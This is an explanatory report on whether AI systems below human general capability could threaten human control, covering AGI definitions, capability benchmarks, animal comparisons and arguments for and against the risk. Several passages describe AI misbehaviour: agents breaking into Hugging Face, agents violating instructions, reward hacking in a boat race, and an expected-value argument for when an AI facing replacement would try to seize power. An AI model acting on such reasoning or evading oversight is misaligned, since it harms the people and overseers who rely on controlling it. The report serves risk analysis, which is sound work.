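# Could AI systems with less-than-human general capability threaten human control?

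## What "below human level" and "human control" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some kinds of mental work better than most people and fail at other kinds that most people find easy. A common assumption is that such systems can threaten jobs but not human control, because a system would have to at least match people in every area before it could escape or overpower them. If this is right, governments can treat every system below human level as a labour policy issue and limit their response to retraining workers, pacing deployment and monitoring employment. If weaker systems can also threaten human control, then those already in use need limits on what they can access and do, and someone has to test them for dangerous abilities before giving them authority.

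"Human level" and "control" are loose terms, and much of the disagreement comes from people using them differently. General capability is how well a system performs across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system has less-than-human general capability when it performs clearly below ordinary people on a significant share of those tasks, even if it does well on others.

### Three meanings of "below human"

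That definition covers very different systems. A system may be weaker than people at everything. It may be weaker on average but stronger at some tasks, for example writing software faster than a professional while being unable to find its way around a building. Or it may equal people at almost everything and lack only a few abilities, such as remembering what happened last week. Even one such gap can put a system below people on many tasks, just as an office worker who remembered nothing from the day before would struggle in most jobs.

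Whether AI could threaten human control may depend on which of the three meanings applies. If a system is weaker than humans at everything, any threat has to come from something other than skill, such as the number of copies or the authority people give it. If it is weaker only on average, it matters where its strengths lie. If it lacks a few abilities, it matters whether people could lose control of it even without those abilities. People who say that AI is "still below human level" usually don't specify which meaning they intend.

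### Scales that use people as the yardstick

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an influential early attempt to define "human level" precisely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people over a broad range of mental work. According to Todd's summary of the main levels in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats the median skilled person, an "expert" AGI beats 90 per cent of skilled people, and a "superintelligent" AI beats everyone, in each case over a wide range of non-physical tasks that include planning and self-evaluation. "Emerging" AGI, which ranks below these, equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues put the general chatbots of 2023 in this category and, according to Todd, kept that rating in a 2025 update.

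The comparison group makes this a stiff standard. Employers do not hire people at random, as Todd points out, so a comparison with skilled people makes sense for predicting what happens to jobs. It also means that a system can rank below "competent" while doing better than an ordinary adult at much of what its users ask for. (People also compare AI systems with animals, a yardstick with difficulties of its own.)

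*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures a profile of abilities instead of a rank. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its ten abilities, which include general knowledge, mathematics, vision, hearing and speed, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, and evaluators test it with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people.

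GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 per cent. Its best result among the ten abilities was 8 points out of 10, for general knowledge. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 per cent. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 6 for hearing. It earned 4 points each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, 3 for speed and none for storing new long-term memories. On this scale, GPT-4 was weaker than an educated adult in every ability, while GPT-5 was weaker on average but matched the adult level in some abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage. They expect that this form of amnesia would severely limit the system despite its high total.

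GPT-5 is the latest model with a published score. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the measure still listed only those two models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a mathematical study of how human and machine thinking change together, takes its AI scores from the same table. The 57 per cent figure therefore describes a model more than a year old and is a poor guide to the systems of autumn 2026.

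A more basic limitation is that the scores are capped. A system earns at most ten points for mathematics, whether it equals a proficient adult or outdoes every living mathematician. Skill beyond the proficient adult's adds nothing to the total, while weaknesses count in full. The cap is reasonable for deciding whether a machine is a complete mind of the human type, but it discards information that may matter a great deal for deciding whether the machine is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They describe current systems as narrower than educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks, concede that other weightings would be defensible, and advise evaluators to report the whole profile because the sum can mislead.

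The profile can mislead too, because developers work around weaknesses. They feed a model very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory, and connect it to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They warn that long inputs are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If the comparison holds for the abilities that bear on control, serious gaps limit the danger a system poses. But even this definition of human level is not a threshold for danger, because the same paper lists kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Cyberwarfare AI", which can design and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire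 resources and defend its existence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, finds that the ten abilities also leave out autonomous agency, and that the approach does not settle whether good performance on request is enough. The omission matters because a system that only answers questions could earn the same score as one that acts for days without supervision. The paper also finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail the definition, since parity has to hold across the full profile.

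In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) finds the phrase "human-level AI" unhelpful because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities, and because AI already has some superhuman capabilities. He proposes three separate properties instead. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A chess program is highly competent in one narrow field, a chatbot has breadth but waits for instructions, and a robot vacuum cleaner acts alone within very tight limits. Aguirre reserves "AGI" for systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. He holds that people are so effective because they combine these properties, and that the same combination would allow machines to replace them wholesale.

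Aguirre's scheme partly supports the common assumption. He argues that people can govern the risks of "Tool AI", systems that are not high in all three properties at once, provided engineers make these tools controllable to a degree that matches their capability. He therefore does not treat weaker systems as safe by default. His scheme also shows that the ordinary label "below human" describes a system's competence but leaves out its autonomy. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, may have wide scope and high autonomy with only middling competence.

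### The uneven profile of 2026 systems

The leading systems of 2026 mix abilities above, at and below human level, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". They have little left to gain on written tests of mathematics and science. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the best models' score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, as around 95 per cent, up from 36 per cent in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the leading score on the three lower tiers rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

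ARC-AGI-3 uses small games to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar situation for itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the test's demands as novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. People can solve every game. The best AI score was about half a per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). That score comes from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), so it is the one to use for comparing models on equal terms. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. So how close a model comes to human level can depend a good deal on the software around it.

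Performance on long projects and physical work is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It also found that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about space and correcting simple mistakes during long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR used a rate of 50 per cent, a much lower bar than reliable completion, and 16 hours is about the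 longest horizon its tasks can measure. In July the United Nations panel still listed complex or multi-step projects and interaction with physical systems, which covers household robots, among the limitations of AI.

| Task | Latest result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Beyond the reach of almost everyone |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | About 95% (United Nations panel, July 2026) | Far above ordinary adults |
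| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, standard harness) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | People can solve every game |
| Complex projects of many steps on a computer | No single score; a remaining limitation in July 2026 | People more dependable |
| Physical work, including household robotics | No single score; a remaining limitation in July 2026 | People ahead |

These systems meet the definition of less-than-human general capability only because of their results in the lower rows. How long that will remain true is uncertain, because the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months.

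### Loss of control, takeover and gradual disempowerment

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This definition covers both an agent that ignores a stop command on one company's servers for an hour and a network of systems that nobody could ever switch off. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, where one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People using different definitions can therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

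Takeover is society-wide loss of control caused by AI systems seizing power against people's will. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence in the economy, culture and the state because AI systems replace them there, without any system seizing power. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which society relies too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active form. Evidence on the passive form looks different and is easy to overlook. For example, they cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. This small effect on one skill is far from disempowerment, but it occurred without any system resisting human control.

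Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy them where the systems have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. The capabilities listed in the report are acting autonomously towards goals, deception, modelling what people believe, awareness of their own situation (such as whether they are being tested), evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of themselves. Experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would suffice, or at what level.

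That list only partly overlaps with the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Planning and modelling other minds appear in both. Persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying appear only among the capabilities for loss of control, while hearing and visual perception, where GPT-5 lost many points, appear only among the ten. Long-term memory is harder to classify, because any plan that runs for weeks would seem to need some substitute for it. A low score for general capability is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a system could threaten human control.

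The deployment condition depends more on people's choices than on the AI's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues break it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do. Delegation, which means giving an AI system a decision and the authority to carry it out, changes all three without making the system more capable. An AI agent of modest ability that is permitted to operate part of a power grid may therefore be more dangerous than a much more capable chatbot that can only converse.

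In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in their severe sense. This was before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, an attack described in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). At the start of July, the United Nations panel framed the problem in terms of autonomy, concluding that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating. None of these statements depends on the systems having reached human level.

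Deliberate misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) released with the panel's report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio distinguished catastrophic harm that AI might cause "on its own" from harm "due to malicious users". A criminal who directs an AI system to attack a hospital still controls it. Weak systems can clearly be dangerous in this way, as many simple tools are, so examples of misuse do little to show whether weak systems can escape control. The two dangers can overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. If that person could no longer stop the system either, the misuse would have led to loss of control.

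## How AI systems are compared with animals

People compare AI systems with animals as well as with humans. They might call a system "as clever as a mouse", or say it still falls short of a cat, the animal that the AI researcher Yann LeCun often uses. To support such claims, researchers can either give a machine tasks that psychologists designed for animals, or estimate how much computation an animal's brain performs and find a computer of equal power. The two methods can give very different results. On some estimates, a single modern chip matches the human brain's computing power, yet in 2024 leading language models, which run on such chips, were worse than young children at finding food in a simulated arena.

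### A test with hidden food

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have spent more than a century devising tests that animals cannot pass by a trick. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until an investigator found that the horse was responding to its questioners' small, unconscious movements. AI systems can pass tests through similar shortcuts, especially when a test closely resembles their training.

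Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues moved these animal experiments into software in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). They built a simulated arena with realistic physics, in which a program steers a ball-shaped agent towards food. A later paper on an updated version, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), describes a test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The test imitates experiments in which psychologists hide a treat in a cup and see whether an infant, a monkey or a parrot can tell where it is.

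The agent starts in a fenced square 40 times its own width and sees only what is in front of it. It cannot move until a green ball, which stands for food, has dropped out of sight behind a wall. Then, at each step, its program receives a new picture and chooses one of nine actions, such as moving forwards, turning six degrees to the left, or doing both at once. If the agent gets round the wall and touches the ball, it earns points and the test ends.

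Speed also affects the score, because an agent loses 1/*t* points at each step of a test with a limit of *t* steps. If the food is worth 2 points and the limit is 500 steps, an agent that goes straight to the wall and arrives after 150 steps scores 2 − 150/500 = 1.7. One that wanders and finds the food after 450 steps scores 1.1, and one that never finds it scores −1. The researchers set a pass mark for each test. With a mark of 1.5, only the agent that took the direct route would pass.

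An agent that has only learned to move towards anything green has nothing to follow once the green ball disappears. But a single pass proves little, because an agent might go behind the wall by luck. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024), a version in which the agent has a four-legged body instead of a ball-shaped one, includes a test that penalizes wrong guesses. The food moves behind a wall from one side, a barrier divides the space behind the wall in two, and the half without food contains a hole.

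### The testbed and the Animal-AI Olympics

The full Animal-AI testbed has 300 tests with three variants each, for 900 tasks in total. They are grouped into ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. The early levels cover moving towards food, choosing the better of two rewards and getting round obstacles. In later levels, the lights go out for a while, food is hidden behind objects, or the agent has to compare quantities or use a block as a tool to reach food.

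"Animal-level" covers a wide range here. Beyret and colleagues reported that simple worms called nematodes can solve some of the easier tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the most complex. Those animals did their tests in laboratories, with real food and barriers. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues therefore call comparisons between the animals' scores and AI systems' scores indirect. They saw tests on people as a step towards letting animals play the same game, perhaps with a joystick or touchscreen.

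In 2019 the testbed's developers ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which attracted more than 60 entries. Entrants could train their agents in the arena with any arrangement of its objects, but they never saw the tests. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Halfway through the competition, the best agents scored around 40 per cent. They were better at navigating and choosing between rewards than at planning or keeping track of things they could no longer see.

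Beyret and colleagues put human performance at close to 100 per cent. The 2022 study treated this as plausible but unproven, since a task that is easy with real objects may be awkward on a screen, so it tested children.

### Children against trained agents

Voudouris and colleagues picked four tasks at random from each level and turned these 40 tasks into an online game. They recruited children aged six to ten through their parents, and 59 children finished every task. They excluded seven who failed more than half of the simplest tasks, possibly because the game had crashed, which left 52. They applied the same rule to the competition agents with complete results, which left 30. The children watched a two-minute video, had practice rounds and got twice as much time as the agents, to allow for slower reactions and the limits of playing in a web browser.

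On average, the children scored 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. Each of the 40 tasks was passed by at least six children. The two best agents, the competition's winner "Trrrrr" and runner-up "ironbar", scored 49 per cent, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. The gap varied greatly between levels. The table shows the chance, calculated from a statistic in the study, that a random agent outscored a random child. Ties count as half, so 50 per cent is an even match.

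| Level | What the player has to do | Chance that an agent outscored a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get past walls, ramps and tunnels | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without entering danger zones | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be, or knock it off a ledge | 13% |
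| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of task in new colours | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Carry on when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger set of rewards | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The difference was statistically significant on all but the first two levels. The agents came relatively close to the children on level 10 because the children also did badly there.

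Voudouris and colleagues suspect from the way the agents failed that they were relying on shortcuts, as Clever Hans did. Changing the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling affected the agents' results on an otherwise simple search for food. Trrrrr passed a test with a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent and the food changed places. Someone who understands how to walk round a fence could do it from either side.

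The comparison has weaknesses. The test partly measured skill at video games, since older children did no better than younger ones in the main analysis, while children with experience of joystick-controlled games showed a different pattern of results. The agents were also early ones, built for a 2019 competition. A few already beat the average child on some tasks, and both leading agents did so in mazes with several arms to search and in some of the tasks where the lights went out.

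A newer system did not close the gap. In the final version of their later paper (2025), Voudouris and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning system that had done well in the game Minecraft. It would have come 25th in the 2019 competition, while a program with a few hand-written rules for steering towards food would have come 27th. Dreamer-v3's odds of passing a task were about six times those of an agent that acted at random. The odds were about 20 times the random agent's for the two competition leaders and 47 times for children.

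### Language models in the same arena

All these agents had trained in the arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots, which had learned mostly from text and pictures, could use that knowledge to navigate it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each controlled the ball. They received written instructions, with tips on distances and obstacles, but no training in the arena. After each move, the model saw a new picture. It could then reason in writing and issue a command to travel a certain distance or turn by a certain angle.

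Each model attempted the same 40 tasks three times. The researchers compared the results with those of the top ten competition agents and all 59 children who had completed the game. The models completed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. They did no better than the top competition agents on any level, and the children did better than the models on all ten.

A second experiment gave the models a worked example, to match the video that the children had watched. This experiment covered only the first three levels, because scores on the harder ones were already close to zero. The example made no notable difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse on both.

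These results probably understate the models' ability to reason about the physical world. A child could correct course at any moment, but a model received no new observation until its whole command had finished, so it could turn all the way around and miss food to one side. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then rolled just past it. They were also limited to 30 commands per task and, unlike the children, could not use experience from one task in the next. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the reasoning they wanted to measure.

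The three models also date from mid-2024, and such results can become outdated quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen rapidly, for example, although its games do not involve moving through a physical space. The 2024 test does show that a model can write working software and still do worse than a child at a task that involves walking round a wall.

### Brains as hardware

The second way of comparing machines with animals is by the amount of computation they perform, regardless of behaviour. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, proposed a well-known scale in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, because engineers already had programs that did a similar job. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match it. The human brain is about 100,000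 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. He placed insects, mice and monkeys on the same scale according to the size of their nervous systems.

Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He combined several methods, including counts of the signals that pass between brain cells. He concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the human brain does, given the right software. He considered any requirement from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second a serious possibility.

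A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a cat's about 30 grams, or roughly one forty-seventh as much. If computation scales with weight, Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain implies about 2 × 10¹³ for a cat's. Nvidia's H100, a chip that data centres have used for AI since 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the kind of numbers that AI models use. One chip would then match the computation of one human brain or 47 cat brains. Using the ends of Carlsmith's range instead, the estimate runs from half a cat brain to 4,700 cat brains per chip.

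Even an exact figure would not show that the chip could do what a cat does. An H100 has the same computing power whether it runs a chess program or a weather forecast, so Carlsmith's estimate depends on having the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability among animals. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but elephants are not more capable than people.

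Results from the Animal-AI arena illustrate how software can matter more than the amount of practice. Ironbar, an agent entered in the arena's competition, and an agent that Voudouris and colleagues trained for comparison both used versions of the same learning method, proximal policy optimisation. The comparison agent trained for 25 million steps, including practice on the test tasks themselves, while ironbar trained for 20 million steps without seeing any of the tests. Ironbar came second, but the comparison agent would have come 61st out of 64, slightly behind an agent that moved at random. Ironbar had the advantage of sharper pictures, but its developer had also adapted the learning method and designed a special sequence of training tasks.

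Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to ask how much computation it would take to train a powerful AI system. One of her reference points in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. She was right to give this figure little weight and rely more on larger ones, because GPT-4 still fell far short of an educated adult after far more training computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, twenty times the figure for a human upbringing.

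### Separating capability from generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing people, other animals and machines with two numbers, rather than the one number assumed when an AI system is ranked against animals on a single scale. Capability is how much a system can do, and generality is how reliably it solves easier tasks before it starts to fail at harder ones. By this definition, an animal with modest abilities can still be highly general.

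The calculation starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

For any given capability, the most orderly system would solve everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. The spread measures how far a real system departs from this pattern:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

The integral under the square root is larger when a system succeeds at harder tasks while failing some easier ones. For the perfectly orderly system, the integral equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero. Generality is the inverse of the spread, Γ = 1/S.

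A test might cover ten abilities, each with tasks spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. Two systems could each solve 40 per cent of the tasks in different ways. One solves every task up to difficulty 4 in all ten abilities, and none above that. The other solves every task in four abilities and none in the remaining six.

| | Mediocre at ten abilities | Excellent at four, helpless at six |
|---|---|---|
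| Share of tasks solved at each difficulty | 100% up to 4, then none | 40% all the way to 10 |
| Capability, Ψ | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| ∫ h ψ(h) dh | 8 | 20 |
| Spread, S | √(16 − 16) = 0 | √(40 − 16) ≈ 4.9 |
| Generality, Γ | Infinite | About 0.2 |

The two systems have the same capability, but their generality is almost as different as it could be. Most real systems would fall somewhere between them. If a system's success rate fell steadily from 100 per cent on the easiest tasks to zero at difficulty 8, its capability would also be 4, and its generality would be about 0.43.

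The average also depends on which questions are chosen, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses this problem to argue that evaluation has to take generality into account. If eight out of every ten tasks came from the specialist's four strong abilities, its average would rise from 40 to 80 per cent, while the other system would stay at 40. Generality alone is not enough either. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that, under an earlier version of the measure, a system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality, although the first can do more.

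Deciding what counts as difficult is a harder problem. The children in the 2022 study did steadily worse as the Animal-AI levels rose, with a correlation of −0.82 between level and average score. For the 30 agents as a group, the correlation was −0.38, too weak to rule out chance. Voudouris and colleagues read such a difference as a possible sign that the agents lacked general abilities. But people had put the levels in order. A machine that finds long division easy and walking hard will look erratic on any scale that follows human difficulty, even if its scores might fall steadily on a different scale.

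For the question of control, the biggest omission from the capability and generality scores is which abilities a system has. Using the scores in the table, a specialist in sight, hearing, balance and catching prey would have the same capability and generality as a specialist in programming, planning, persuasion and evading oversight.

### What "cat-level" leaves out

Tests from animal research cover perception, spatial understanding, memory for places and objects, and physical common sense. These abilities are worth testing in a machine, particularly one that will drive a car or work in a kitchen, and written exams largely miss them. The tests are also hard to pass by repeating text from the internet.

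Comparisons with animals can also reflect the ability to survive unaided, which exam scores don't measure. Level 1 of the testbed, which only requires reaching food, has no counterpart in animal experiments because researchers assume that any living creature can feed itself. A cat can find food, avoid danger and live for years without instructions, while an AI system depends on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. If someone calls a system less capable than a cat and means that it could not survive unaided, that is relevant to how long it could operate against people's wishes.

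These tests don't measure most of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list, though. The Animal-AI testbed contains no language, computer code or other minds to deceive. Neither its agent nor a cat can copy itself, open a network connection or use someone's password. An AI system can have all of these abilities and still do badly in the arena. For example, GPT-4o could write programs and converse in dozens of languages, yet it struggled to find a green ball.

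According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify and test agents, Morris and colleagues accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but their definition of general AI does not require it. A system could therefore meet the definition and still have less physical skill than a cat.

The description "below cat level" is a useful warning for people buying household robots, but it is weak evidence that an agent with access to a company's servers is harmless. Passing animal tests would be equally weak evidence that a system is dangerous. Ironbar could outperform the average child in a maze, yet there was no serious risk of losing control of it. Pathogens and invasive species show that even living things that rank low in intelligence can be dangerous.

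## The case that weaker systems only displace labour

The labour-only case is the argument that weaker AI can displace workers but cannot threaten human control. No single author defends all of it. Its parts come from authors who disagree with one another, some of whom reject its conclusion. Together, the parts make a stronger argument than simply claiming that AI isn't clever enough.

### LeCun and the house cat

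Yann LeCun is the best-known source of that bare claim. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about the risks of AI, but LeCun is not. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

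In October 2024, LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that a cat can plan, reason to some extent, remember things for a long time and form a picture in its mind of how the physical world works, and that leading AI systems can do none of these things. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* summarises the interview. Earlier that year, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

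The four missing abilities matter for control because taking over a society would be a long project in the physical world, against people who would adapt once they noticed. A system with no model of the world could not foresee the effects of its actions. Without lasting memory it would lose track of any plan that ran for months, and without reasoning or planning it could not adjust when people did something unexpected. The same system could still translate documents or answer customers' questions, because an employer can divide that work into short, separate tasks.

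LeCun's view has changed little as AI has improved. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself anywhere (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

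Yann LeCun now exempts mathematics and software development from his claim that AI only reproduces knowledge people already have. He made the exception in Seoul in October 2026, where he also repeated that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). This is a large exception for the question of control, because someone who fears that agents will break into computers has little reason to feel reassured if software is one of the things AI does well.

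LeCun's second argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on the first. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he also had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed poor human oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments developers use to contain AI systems, and called the incidents "totally preventable". In another talk, covered in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compared fears about AI and security to the spam and scams that came with email, which engineers also dealt with.

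In Seoul he added that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft if it followed suitable safety standards. He also argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity. If he is right, people will have time to notice each new ability and respond to it.

LeCun only partly supports the labour-only case, because he thinks weaker systems are safe but doesn't accept that they will put large numbers of people out of work. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of heavy job losses, LeCun said that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026).

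Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the clearest statement of a threshold at human-level intelligence. It accepts that existing systems sometimes pursue goals in ways their developers did not want, but argues that because these systems are narrow, the harm stays within particular domains, even when it is severe. It calls the situation "vastly different" for systems that match or surpass human intelligence, which might compete with people for resources and resist being stopped.

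This works well for a chess program but less well for the chatbots that the commentary also counts as narrow, because they can discuss almost any subject and write software for almost any industry. The commentary's view that progress had slowed is also out of date, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows.

### Why a weak system might cooperate

A more careful argument is that limiting what a system can do makes it easier to keep under control. Carlsmith (2021) makes this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, even though he considers the danger serious. He put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

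One reason is that people can more easily predict and correct a less capable system. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose developers wanted it to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. Carlsmith says such faults are generally easy to fix in fairly weak systems that face a limited range of situations.

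Less capable systems would also find it harder to get, keep and use power. Carlsmith concludes that they have more reason to cooperate with people and accept what people give them than to try deception or force.

Suppose an AI system has a goal of its own. It can advance that goal by 10 units if it keeps working for people, by 100 units if it seizes power, and by nothing if it tries to seize power and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt gains it 100*p* units on average, which is more than 10 only when *p* is above 10 per cent. A weak system with a 1 per cent chance would gain only 1 unit on average, so it does better by continuing to work for people.

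The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the system's operators are about to replace it, further cooperation might be worth only half a unit, and then even a 1 per cent chance of seizing power is worth taking. The calculation also assumes that the system knows its chances. A system that plans badly may also misjudge whether its plan will work, so it might try to seize power with almost no hope of success and do damage before it fails.

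Carlsmith compares controlling an AI system's circumstances to dealing with a contractor. The customer pays for the work, keeps the contractor away from the company bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. This can work even if the contractor cares only about money. But it depends on the contractor's abilities, because one who was good at hacking might get into the account anyway.

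Businesses can automate many kinds of work with separate, specialised systems, so they may not need a single system that can do everything. In Carlsmith's example, a system skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy could be just as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. But he warns that a well-coordinated group of specialised systems can behave like one general system.

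### Ability, power and physical resources

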